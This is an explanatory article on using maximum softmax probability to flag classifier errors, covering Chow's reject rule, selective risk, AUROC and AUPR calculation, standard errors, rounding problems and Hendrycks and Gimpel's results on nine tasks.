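# Detecting classifier errors with softmax confidence and AUROC: the Hendrycks and Gimpel baseline and its limits

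## Rejecting predictions by their softmax probability

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a handwritten digit as one of the numerals 0 to 9, an email as spam or not spam, or a scan with a diagnosis. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. Such a network returns a class for every input, but the class alone doesn't show whether it is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, write that classifiers often "fail silently". They give the example of a medical model that makes confident diagnoses in difficult cases it should have referred to a doctor.

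One remedy for classifier errors is to give each prediction a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the prediction is correct, and to withhold predictions with low scores. A neural network classifier already computes a candidate for this score, the softmax probability of the class it predicts.

### Logits, softmax and MSP

The last layer of the network outputs one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, …, zₙ of a classifier with n classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

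pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The largest of these numbers is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which some papers call softmax response. Because the exponential function is increasing, the MSP always belongs to the predicted class. For example, a network that sorts animal photographs into three classes might output the logits 4, 2 and 1 for one photograph.

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Softmax probability | Softmax probability with a cat logit of 5 |
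|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 | 0.936 |
| Dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 | 0.047 |
| Fox | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 | 0.017 |

The prediction is "cat" and the MSP is 0.844. The last column shows the effect of adding 1 to the cat logit. Its exponential grows by a factor of 2.72, and the MSP rises to 0.936. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many unduly high probabilities to this fast growth, since a small change in the logits can shift the whole distribution. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 100 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

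### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Rejecting a prediction means withholding it because its confidence score is below a chosen threshold, and passing the input to a person or another system. Coverage is the fraction of inputs on which the system keeps its prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among those predictions.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate both with ResNet18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. At full coverage, the network misclassifies about 5% of the test images. An MSP threshold that lowers coverage to 80% reduces selective risk to about 0.5%. On the 10,000 test images, this cuts undetected errors from roughly 500 to roughly 40. The threshold also rejects 2,000 images, about 1,540 of which the network had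 classified correctly, so most rejections in this example are false alarms. Whether the threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and how much work a second look takes.

A higher threshold usually lowers selective risk, but is not guaranteed to. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, plot selective risk against coverage for EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate classifier of ImageNet photographs. Its selective risk never falls below 5%, and at low coverage, raising the threshold increases the risk.

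Calibration is a separate property. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions are right, so that predictions with a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between mean probability and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

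Galil and colleagues show with two imaginary stock-market classifiers how far calibration can come apart from usefulness for rejection. Model A is right 95% of the time and attaches 0.95 to every prediction. It is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold can separate its errors from its successes. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but attaches 0.6 to each correct prediction and 0.4 to each wrong one. Its probabilities are far off, since the predictions at 0.6 are always right and those at 0.4 never are. With a threshold of 0.5, however, it has a coverage of 40% and a selective risk of zero. What Model B has is a perfect ranking: its score puts every correct prediction above every wrong one. (AUROC, the measure on which much of this literature relies, is the chance that a correct prediction gets a higher score than a wrong one.)

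### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines for reading printed characters, derived the best possible rejection rule in 1957 and returned to it in 1970. Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow's derivation uses the posterior, the true probability of each class given the input.

Let an error cost 1, a correct prediction 0 and a rejection d. For an input x, write m(x) for the largest posterior. The best available prediction is the class with that posterior. It is wrong with probability 1 − m(x), so its expected cost is 1 − m(x). Rejecting costs d whatever the true class is. Rejection is therefore the cheaper choice exactly when

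1 − m(x) > d, which is the same as m(x) < 1 − d.

At equality, predicting and rejecting have the same expected loss. With d = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. If the softmax probabilities in the table were true posteriors, predicting "cat" at 0.844 would have an expected loss of 0.156, more than the 0.1 for rejecting, so the system should reject. At 0.936, the expected loss would be 0.064, so the system should keep the prediction.

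Real costs are seldom 0 and 1. In Chow's (1970) conversion, d is the extra cost of a rejection over a correct answer, divided by the extra cost of an error over a correct answer. If a misread cheque costs 20 euros to put right, a clerk's inspection costs 2 euros and a correct reading costs nothing, then d is 0.1. The inspection cost should include the cost of the clerk's own mistakes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that varies by input, so the threshold varies with it.

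Under this rule, every kept input has an error probability of at most d, so selective risk cannot exceed d. With n classes, the largest posterior is never below 1/n, so the rule rejects nothing once d is above 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two classes. Lowering the threshold very slightly would readmit inputs of which a fraction d are misclassified. With d = 0.1, nine in ten of them would be right. Removing the last few errors therefore means rejecting many correct predictions, and the number rejected with each error grows as the threshold rises.

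Chow also applied the rule to two equally common classes whose measurements follow normal distributions with the same spread. The rule then rejects measurements in a band around the midpoint between the two means. With means at −1 and +1, a standard deviation of 1 and d = 0.1, the band runs from about −1.10 to +1.10. Rejecting the 52% of inputs that fall in this band reduces undetected errors from 15.9% to 1.8% of all inputs. If an error counts as 1 and a rejection as 0.1, the average loss per input falls from 0.159 to 0.070, so rejecting more than half the inputs is worthwhile with these weights.

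Thresholding the largest posterior is justified only when all errors carry the same loss. In his 1957 paper, Chow already allowed for unequal losses, remarking that misreading a four as an asterisk may matter less than misreading it as a nine. The system must then compare the expected loss of its best prediction with the loss of rejecting. Suppose the posteriors for a scan are 0.92 for healthy and 0.08 for ill, and the losses are 5 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.1 for a rejection. The expected loss is 0.4 for answering "healthy" and 0.92 for answering "ill", so the system should reject, even though the largest posterior is 0.92.

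### The condition on the score

Chow's rule uses posterior probabilities, while a network outputs softmax probabilities. If the two are equal for every input, MSP is the optimal confidence score for errors of equal cost, as Cattelan and Silva note. This equality is sufficient but not necessary. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) compare three versions of the problem: minimising total cost, maximising coverage while holding selective risk below a target, and minimising selective risk while holding coverage above a target. They prove that all three have the same solution, which is to order the inputs by the probability that the prediction is wrong, keep those below a cut-off and reject those above it, choosing randomly where needed for inputs exactly on it. The three problems differ only in where the cut-off falls.

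If a system keeps a riskier input and rejects an equally common safer one, swapping them reduces errors without changing coverage. So a score only has to rank the inputs correctly, whatever its numerical values. The square of the largest posterior would work as well as the posterior itself if the threshold moved from 0.9 to 0.81. A user who trusts only the ranking of the MSPs therefore can't justify setting the threshold at 1 − d and has to find it from data.

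Calibration does not guarantee that MSP ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. If MSP is calibrated, 1 − d is the best threshold for a system that uses only MSP, but another score may carry more information about the same inputs. For example, Model A has the same MSP for every prediction. With d = 0.1, the best option using that score is to keep every prediction, which gives an average loss of 0.05. A score that identified exactly the 5% of predictions that are wrong would reduce the average loss to 0.005.

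The rule also assumes that the classifier always chooses the most probable class, but a trained network sometimes does not. For example, it may label an image that is plainly a 5 as a 3. The largest posterior is then close to 1, but the posterior of the chosen class is close to 0, so the prediction should be rejected. Franc and colleagues cover this case by ordering inputs by the risk of the classifier's actual prediction.

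A network's softmax output may fail the condition because the formula yields positive numbers that add up to 1 for any logits, whether or not the network has learned anything. Training pushes the output towards the posterior, since the standard loss, cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the two are equal. But training can be relied on to reach the posterior only with unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent it, and a procedure that finds the minimum. Franc and colleagues list the same three idealised assumptions for their own methods of learning a score, and presume that real data violate all of them. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the posteriors impossible in practice.

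*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated posterior probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose a network's probabilities are too high for cats and too low for dogs, so that cat predictions at 0.95 are right 85% of the time and dog predictions at 0.85 are right 95% of the time. A single threshold of 0.9 keeps these cat predictions and rejects the dog predictions, even though the dog predictions are more reliable. Keeping these dog predictions while rejecting the cat predictions requires a separate threshold for each class.

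### From cheque readers to a general baseline

In 1957, Chow was designing a system at the Burroughs Corporation to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques, where worn printing and electrical noise could make one character resemble another. His design has one channel per character, which computes how probable that character is given the signal, and another that rejects the signal when no character is probable enough. The rule's weak point is that these probabilities depend on an estimate of the noise, and Chow already conceded that a realistic estimate is usually hard to obtain.

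Neural network classifiers also adopted the reject option. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1990) described a network that read digits from US postal codes and misclassified 3.4% of 2,707 test digits. The team at AT&T Bell Laboratories argued that users care less about this figure than about how many digits a machine must reject to reach a given accuracy. Their system kept a prediction only if it met three conditions: the strongest output was above one threshold, the second strongest was below another, and the difference between them was above a third. Rejecting 5.7% of the digits brought the error rate down to 1%. About 150 rejections therefore removed about 65 of 92 errors, far fewer rejections per error removed than in Chow's normal example. For the handwritten digits alone, reaching 1% required rejecting 9%. Both rejection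 rates are somewhat optimistic because the team set the thresholds on the same test digits. The outputs were also not softmax probabilities. Training pushed the correct output towards +1 and the others towards −1, so Chow's 1 − d had no direct meaning for them.

*A Method for Improving Classification Reliability of Multi-layer Perceptrons* (1995), by De Stefano, Tortorella, L. P. Cordella and others, gives a systematic way to choose the threshold. The user supplies a function that assigns values to correct answers, errors and rejections for the application, and the method uses statistics gathered after training to pick the threshold that maximises that function. The method works with a network of any size or structure, and the trial used about 300,000 printed and hand-printed characters. Galil and colleagues cite this work as an early source for softmax response.

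By 2016, thresholding a network's top output was an old engineering practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel made it a common baseline by applying MSP without tuning to image, text and speech tasks, scoring it with measures that do not depend on a threshold, and inviting others to beat it.

### Three causes of low confidence

A low MSP can arise in three quite different ways, and the number does not reveal which of them is at work.

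The input may be hard, meaning that it has one right class, which an informed person would name, but the network has not learned to tell that class from similar ones. More training data or a better network can raise the MSP on such inputs, and a human reviewer can classify them in the meantime.

An input is ambiguous when more than one class is reasonable. The true posterior is then split between classes, as at the midpoint between Chow's two normal distributions, so even a network that matched it perfectly would output a low MSP. Le Cun and colleagues found that some of the digit images their network misclassified were ambiguous even to humans. Further training does not help with such inputs, and a reviewer may also have to guess.

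The third possibility is an unfamiliar input, from a different source than the training data. It may belong to none of the known classes, such as a letter given to a digit classifier. Softmax still divides a total of 1 among the ten digits. Because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, logits of −4, −6 and −7 yield the same MSP of 0.844 as the 4, 2 and 1 in the table, even if they reflect weak evidence for every class. Low confidence is therefore a less reliable sign here than in the other two cases. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, its MSP averaged 91%. Unfamiliar inputs also don't always lead to errors. The postal-code network of Le Cun and colleagues correctly classified several digits drawn in styles quite unlike anything in its training set, and a system that rejected every unfamiliar input would have discarded those correct answers.

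## Computing the score and drawing the ROC curve

To measure how well a network's MSP ranks correct predictions above errors, an evaluator needs a held-out set (labelled inputs not used to train the network or to choose between versions of it). A network usually makes far fewer errors on its training inputs than it will in use.

The evaluator runs the network on every held-out input, records the predicted class and its MSP, and marks the prediction correct if it matches the label and wrong otherwise. The remaining steps use only the MSPs and these marks.

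In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) applied this procedure to a ResNet-18 trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Gogulapati used another 2,000 photographs to choose the best version of the network and the 10,000 official test photographs for the final measurement. The network misclassified 708 of the test photographs.

Ten predictions are enough to show the whole calculation. Suppose the seven correct ones have MSPs of 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.88, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.55, and the three wrong ones have MSPs of 0.91, 0.70 and 0.41.

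### Sweeping the threshold

Rejection here works like a medical test that looks for errors instead of illness. Errors are the positive class. A rejected error is a true positive, and a rejected correct prediction is a false positive, or false alarm. Two rates describe any threshold:

true positive rate = rejected errors / all errors

false positive rate = rejected correct predictions / all correct predictions

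The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. To draw it, the evaluator starts with a threshold low enough to keep every prediction, then raises it past one prediction at a time. Because there are three errors and seven correct predictions, each rejected error moves the curve up by 1/3 and each rejected correct prediction moves it right by 1/7.

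| MSP of newly rejected prediction | Mark | True positive rate | False positive rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.41 | Wrong | 1/3 | 0 | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | Correct | 1/3 | 1/7 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.62 | Correct | 1/3 | 2/7 | 70% | 29% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 2/3 | 2/7 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 | Correct | 2/3 | 3/7 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.88 | Correct | 2/3 | 4/7 | 40% | 25% |
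| 0.91 | Wrong | 1 | 4/7 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.94 | Correct | 1 | 5/7 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Correct | 1 | 6/7 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.99 | Correct | 1 | 1 | 0% | Undefined |

A threshold of 0.85 falls between 0.80 and 0.88, so it corresponds to the row for 0.80. The system keeps five of the ten predictions, and one of those five is wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. The threshold catches two of the three errors but also flags three of the seven correct predictions as errors.

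With thousands of predictions, the steps become too small to see and the curve looks smooth. In Gogulapati's experiment, rejecting the 1,000 test photographs with the lowest MSPs catches 425 of the 708 errors and discards 575 of the 9,292 correct predictions. This gives a point on the curve with a false positive rate of 0.06 and a true positive rate of 0.60. Rejecting 5,000 photographs catches 700 errors, but the false positive rate rises to 0.46.

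### The area and the pairs

AUROC is the area under this curve. In the example, the curve has a height of 1/3 over the first two sevenths of the horizontal axis, 2/3 over the next two and 1 over the last three:

2/7 × 1/3 + 2/7 × 2/3 + 3/7 × 1 = 2/21 + 4/21 + 9/21 = 15/21 ≈ 0.714

Pairing each error with each correct prediction gives the same number. The three errors and seven correct predictions form 21 pairs. The error at 0.41 has a lower MSP than all seven correct predictions, the error at 0.70 is below five of them, and the error at 0.91 is below three. MSP therefore orders 7 + 5 + 3 = 15 of the 21 pairs correctly.

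The two calculations agree because each step to the right adds a column to the area under the curve. Each column corresponds to one correct prediction, and its height is the share of errors already rejected, meaning those with a lower MSP than that prediction. Adding up the columns therefore counts the pairs in which the error has a lower MSP than the correct prediction, so the area can be read as a probability.

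Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain this equivalence to radiologists, who were using ROC curves to judge how well readers of medical images separate diseased from healthy patients. They stress that it holds whatever the distributions of the two groups of scores. They also point out that the Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney test, an older statistical test of whether values in one group tend to be larger than values in another, is based on the same share of correctly ordered pairs.

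The test provides a shortcut for large sets. If we rank the ten predictions from 1 for the lowest MSP to 10 for the highest, the seven correct predictions have ranks 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which add up to 43. The smallest possible sum of seven ranks is 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28, and the excess, 43 − 28 = 15, is the number of well-ordered pairs. This method needs only one sort, even for a test set with 169 errors in 10,000 predictions, which has about 1.66 million pairs.

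Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers report the same information on another scale, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. Galil and colleagues note that gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1. This holds when there are no ties. In the example, 15 of the 21 pairs are well ordered and 6 are badly ordered, so gamma is (15 − 6) / 21 = 0.429.

### Tied scores

If an error and a correct prediction have the same MSP, the pair counts as half. If the correct prediction at 0.88 instead had an MSP of 0.91, equal to that of one of the errors, the count would be 15.5 and AUROC would be 0.738. No threshold can reject one of the two tied predictions without the other, so the curve moves up and right at the same time, along a sloping line, and the area under that line gives the pair the same half credit.

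The stock-market Model A assigns 0.95 confidence to every prediction, so every pair of one correct and one incorrect prediction ties. Its ROC curve is therefore a straight diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and its AUROC is 0.5.

Ties are common when a score takes few values. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale, and 310 of the 2,958 pairs of a normal and an abnormal scan tied. Counting each tie as half gave an area of 0.893, slightly below the 0.911 from a fitted smooth curve. MSP should have few ties, since it can take any value between 1/n and 1 for n classes. But if any occur, a program that sorts the predictions and ignores ties counts each tied pair as 1 or 0, depending on the order of the file. In the example with the tie at 0.91, it would report either 0.762 or 0.714.

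### Which class is positive

Papers differ on which class is positive, so a reader has to check the convention before using a reported rate. Gogulapati counts errors as positive, while Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, count correct predictions. Under their convention, a true positive is a correct prediction that the system keeps, and a false positive is an error that it keeps. At the 0.85 threshold, this makes the true positive rate 4/7 instead of 2/3, and the false positive rate 1/3 instead of 3/7.

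AUROC is the same whether correct predictions or errors are the positive class, provided the sign of the score is reversed when the classes are switched. The switch moves each point (x, y) of the curve to (1 − y, 1 − x), which reflects the curve in the diagonal from top left to bottom right and leaves its area unchanged. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the argument in terms of pairs. If S is the score of a correct prediction and E the score of an error, then S > E exactly when −E > −S, so every correctly ranked pair stays correctly ranked. An evaluator who switches the labels but forgets to reverse the sign gets 1 − AUROC, here 0.286. A value well below 0.5 is often a sign of this mistake.

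### Precision, recall and AUPR

A clerk who checks rejected predictions may care less about false alarms as a share of all correct predictions than about how many of the rejected items are errors. This share is the precision. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. With errors as the positive class:

precision = rejected errors / all rejected predictions

recall = rejected errors / all errors

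At the 0.85 threshold, precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/3. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for all thresholds, and AUPR is the area under it. Joining the points with straight lines can distort the area, so evaluators usually compute average precision instead, which is the mean of the precisions measured as the rising threshold passes each error. In the example, precision is 1/1 when the threshold passes 0.41, 2/4 when it passes 0.70 and 3/7 when it passes 0.91, so AUPR is 0.643.

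The same scores and marks also give an AUPR with correct predictions as the positive class. Precision is then the share of kept predictions that are correct, which equals 1 minus selective risk. As the threshold falls from the highest score past each of the seven correct predictions, precision is 1, 1, 1, 4/5, 5/6, 6/8 and 7/9, and AUPR is 0.880.

AUPR depends on the choice because the denominator of precision includes rejected predictions from both groups. The true and false positive rates are each computed within one group, so the size of the other group doesn't affect them. If the test set held ten copies of each correct prediction and the same three errors, AUROC would remain 0.714, but AUPR for errors would fall from 0.643 to 0.387, because every threshold would reject ten times as many correct predictions.

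A score that orders predictions at random has an AUPR about equal to the share of positives, or base rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore report the base rate next to each AUPR, treating first errors and then correct predictions as positives. Their digit classifier misclassified 1.69% of 10,000 test images. With errors as positives, the AUPR was 48%, against a base rate of 1.7%. With correct predictions as positives, it was 100% after rounding, against a base rate of 98%. The 100% is little evidence that the score works, since a random score would have reached about 98%.

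AUPR for errors is hard to compare between classifiers for the same reason. Jaeger and colleagues observe that it is typically highest early in training, when the network still makes many errors, so a rising AUPR can mean that the classifier has got worse. AUROC does not depend arithmetically on the error rate, but the error rate does affect what a given AUROC means in practice.

### Sampling error

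An AUROC from a test set is an estimate, and another sample of inputs would have given a somewhat different number. Hanley and McNeil provide a formula for its standard error. For an AUROC of A, with m errors and n correct predictions:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn) )

Q₁ is the probability that two random errors both have lower MSPs than a random correct prediction. Q₂ is the probability that one random error has a lower MSP than both of two random correct predictions. These terms are needed because the pairs are not independent, since each error appears in n of them. An evaluator can estimate both probabilities from the data or use an approximation that assumes exponentially distributed scores:

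Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had 169 errors, 9,831 correct predictions and an AUROC of 0.97. The approximation gives Q₁ = 0.9417, Q₂ = 0.9552 and a standard error of about 0.009. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUROC, runs from about 0.95 to 0.99.

In Hanley and McNeil's approximation, the classifier's errors must be the abnormal cases. The approximation assumes that scores are more spread out among abnormal cases than normal ones, which suits MSP because correct predictions tend to have scores close to 1. Swapping the two groups would give a misleadingly small standard error of 0.0025.

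The standard error depends mostly on the number of errors when correct predictions far outnumber them. The formula is then close to √((Q₂ − A²) / m), which doesn't contain n, the number of correct predictions. The digit classifier's standard error would stay at 0.009 even with ten times as many correct predictions. Halving it would take four times as many errors. A large test set can therefore give an imprecise AUROC if the classifier is very accurate. In the example with ten predictions and three errors, the standard error is about 0.20, so the AUROC of 0.714 is not evidence that MSP does better than chance.

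The symmetric interval is also unreliable when the AUROC is close to 1. With 40 errors in 10,000 and the same AUROC of 0.97, the standard error would be 0.019, and the upper end of the interval would be above 1, the highest possible AUROC. Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that estimates close to 1 have a longer tail towards 0.5, and they advise an asymmetric interval in such cases.

Comparing two AUROCs requires even more errors. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true values of 0.825 and 0.90, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, requires 176 normal and 176 abnormal cases for each AUROC. A classifier with a 5% error rate would make 176 errors on about 3,500 labelled inputs.

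That calculation assumes separate test sets. Two scores for the same predictions can be compared much more precisely, because both are computed on the same easy and hard inputs. Gogulapati drew 2,000 bootstrap samples, each of 10,000 test photographs picked at random with replacement, and computed the AUROCs of all the scores on each sample. MSP's AUROC was 0.923, with a standard error of about 0.007 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. The AUROCs of MSP and entropy, a measure of how evenly softmax spreads its probability over the classes, differed by only 0.0003. The 95% interval for that difference ran from just below zero to 0.0007, far narrower than separate intervals for the two scores would suggest. Such intervals account for the choice of test photographs but not for the randomness of training, which can only be measured by retraining the network.

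### Rounding errors

Numerical precision can cause a larger error than sampling. Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when the AUROC of MSP dropped after they stored logits as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers to save disk space. They then found that even at the usual 32 bits, much of the ranking was lost for some networks. On the CIFAR-10 test set, they compared a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

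| Network | Accuracy | AUROC at 16 bits | AUROC at 32 bits | AUROC at 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 94.4% | 0.920 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Vision transformer | 98.8% | 0.693 | 0.859 | 0.949 |

The vision transformer's predictions and accuracy were the same in all three columns. At 32 bits, its MSP seems to rank errors much worse than the convolutional network's, but at 64 bits it ranks them slightly better. An evaluator using the default setting would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which network's confidence to trust.

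The fault lies in how computers store numbers close to 1. Let z_max be the largest logit, and let s be the sum of exp(z_j − z_max) over all the other classes. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_max) gives

MSP = 1 / (1 + s).

When a network is very confident, s can be so small that the computer rounds 1 + s to exactly 1, which makes the MSP exactly 1 too. The limit below which this happens is called the unit roundoff. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists it for the common number formats. The size of its natural logarithm gives how far the largest logit must be above the second largest for the MSP to round to 1, when no other logit contributes significantly to s.

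| Format | Unit roundoff | Logit gap at which MSP reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 0.0039 | 5.5 |
| fp16 (16 bits) | 0.00049 | 7.6 |
| fp32 (32 bits) | 0.00000006 | 16.6 |
| fp64 (64 bits) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.7 |

At 32 bits, a wrong prediction with a gap of 18 and a correct one with a gap of 25 both round to an MSP of 1. The gaps rank the pair correctly, but the tie counts for only half in the AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues report a rounding error rate of 82% for the vision transformer at 32 bits, against 1.5% for the less confident convolutional network. Rounding therefore affects accurate, confident networks most. It also affects the system in use, because no threshold can separate predictions that all have an MSP of exactly 1.

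A very small s barely changes the softmax probability, so Blanchard and colleagues consider it safe to form 1 + s in the computation. However, the ranking of confident predictions depends on these small differences.

Rounding can also raise a score if it creates ties and the program breaks them by file order. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, studied models that rank documents by relevance to a query. One model scored 78.5 on a standard ranking measure in bfloat16 and 77.5 in fp32. Its bfloat16 score fell to 69.4 when averaged over all possible orders of the tied documents, probably because relevant documents tended to come first in the data files. Listing correct predictions first could inflate AUROC in the same way.

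### Ranking by log-odds

Yang and colleagues address this by converting the logits to 32 bits just before the final scoring step, which brought the model's score to 77.4 and removed most of the ties. For MSP, Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64 bits, and *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) also uses them. Conversion cannot restore differences between logits that the network or the storage format has already rounded away. Even with 64 bits, the vision transformer still had rounding errors at a rate of 1.9%.

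A better remedy is to avoid numbers close to 1 altogether. From MSP = 1 / (1 + s) it follows that 1 − MSP = s / (1 + s). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that softmax assigns to the predicted class, and the logarithm of the odds is the log-odds:

log(MSP / (1 − MSP)) = log(1 / s) = −log s

The log-odds rise whenever the MSP rises, so they rank predictions as an unrounded MSP would and give the same AUROC. They have no upper limit at which different predictions would get the same score. With one serious competing class, logit gaps of 18 and 25 give log-odds of 18 and 25. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) uses the same transformation to choose between image crops whose probabilities had all reached 100%.

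For the animal photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, s is exp(−2) + exp(−3) = 0.185, and the log-odds are 1.69. Raising the cat logit from 4 to 5 raises the log-odds to 2.69. An MSP threshold t corresponds to a log-odds threshold of log(t / (1 − t)), so 0.85 becomes 1.73. With either score, the system rejects the photograph when the cat logit is 4 and keeps it when the logit is 5.

The program must compute −log s directly from the logits. Taking the log-odds of an MSP that already reads 1 means dividing by zero. If the gaps are extremely large, s itself can round to zero, which happens beyond a gap of about 103 at 32 bits. Subtracting the second-largest logit, z₂, instead of the largest avoids this:

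−log s = z_max − z₂ − log(1 + r)

Here r is the sum of exp(z_j − z₂) over the classes other than the top two. For the photograph, this gives 2 − log(1 + exp(−1)) = 1.69 again.

Jaeger and colleagues also suggest temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant before softmax. A constant above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits, which reduces rounding but produces a different score. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that increasing transformations of the score don't affect AUROC, whereas changing the scale of the logits can reorder the softmax confidences. For example, in a ten-class problem, one prediction might have a single logit 2 below the top and the other eight 20 below, while another has all nine 4.5 below. Their MSPs are 0.88 and 0.91, but dividing the logits by 2 changes these to 0.73 and 0.51, which reverses their order. The new order may detect errors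 better or worse, but its AUROC no longer measures the original MSP.

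## What Hendrycks and Gimpel measured

Hendrycks and Gimpel released their paper in 2016 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. They used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to distinguish a trained classifier's errors from its correct predictions on new inputs. They also used it to distinguish inputs like the training data from those that came from an unfamiliar source.

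### Error detection on nine tasks

For the first problem, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained nine classifiers and computed the AUROC and AUPR of MSP on each classifier's test predictions. Three of them sorted images. The one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was a small network with three layers of 256 neurons. They trained wide residual networks, a much larger design, for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes.

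Most of the six text classifiers were simpler. One judged whether an IMDB film review was positive or negative by applying a linear formula to the average of its word vectors (50 learned numbers for each word). Three sorted newsgroup posts or Reuters news stories by subject. The other two were part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. One tagged Wall Street Journal articles and the other tagged tweets.

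| Task | Classes | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR for errors | AUPR by chance | Mean MSP of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 1.7% | 0.97 | 48% | 1.7% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 43% | 5% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 62% | 21% | 66% |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 11.9% | 0.82 | 36% | 12% | 74% |
| Newsgroup posts | 15 | 7.3% | 0.89 | 42% | 7.3% | 53% |
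| Reuters stories | 6 | 2.5% | 0.89 | 35% | 2.5% | 77% |
| Reuters stories | 40 | 7.6% | 0.91 | 45% | 7.6% | 62% |
| Newswire tagging | 45 | 3.7% | 0.96 | 51% | 3.7% | 71% |
| Twitter tagging | 25 | 12.6% | 0.89 | 53% | 13% | 69% |

All nine AUROCs differ from 0.5 with high significance on the Wilcoxon test. MSP did worst on film reviews, where it scored the error higher than the correct prediction in about 18% of pairs. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score close to entropy and got results close to MSP's.

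For images, AUROC fell as the error rate rose, but the text results don't follow this pattern. The six-subject Reuters classifier misclassified 2.5% of stories and the Twitter tagger mislabeled 12.6% of words, yet both had an AUROC of 0.89. The film review classifier had a lower AUROC than the CIFAR-100 network, even though the CIFAR-100 network made errors far more often. Since the tasks also differed in their networks and numbers of classes, the table can't show what caused these differences in AUROC.

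MSP looks less effective when measured by AUPR than by AUROC. On CIFAR-10, its AUPR for errors was 43%, against a chance level of 5%. On average, errors were therefore almost nine times as common among rejected predictions as among all predictions, but more than half of the rejections were still false alarms. On CIFAR-100, the AUPR was higher, at 62%, even though the AUROC was lower. This was only about three times the chance level of 21%.

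### Misleading values, informative order

The last column of the table supports the first of Hendrycks and Gimpel's two findings, that softmax probabilities are misleading as direct measures of confidence. Wrong predictions had an average MSP of 80% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on MNIST. Someone who saw only a probability that high would have little reason to suspect an error.

However, high average confidence on errors does not prove poor calibration. Model A, the perfectly calibrated stock-market classifier, averages 95% confidence on its errors. A calibrated network could also average 80% confidence on its errors in a task with a 5% error rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not report how often predictions with similar MSPs were right.

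The digit classifier's average MSP of 91% on random noise is harder to justify, because noise contains no digit and every prediction for it is wrong. The CIFAR-100 network's average MSP on noise was 77%, although equal probabilities for all 100 classes would give an MSP of 1%.

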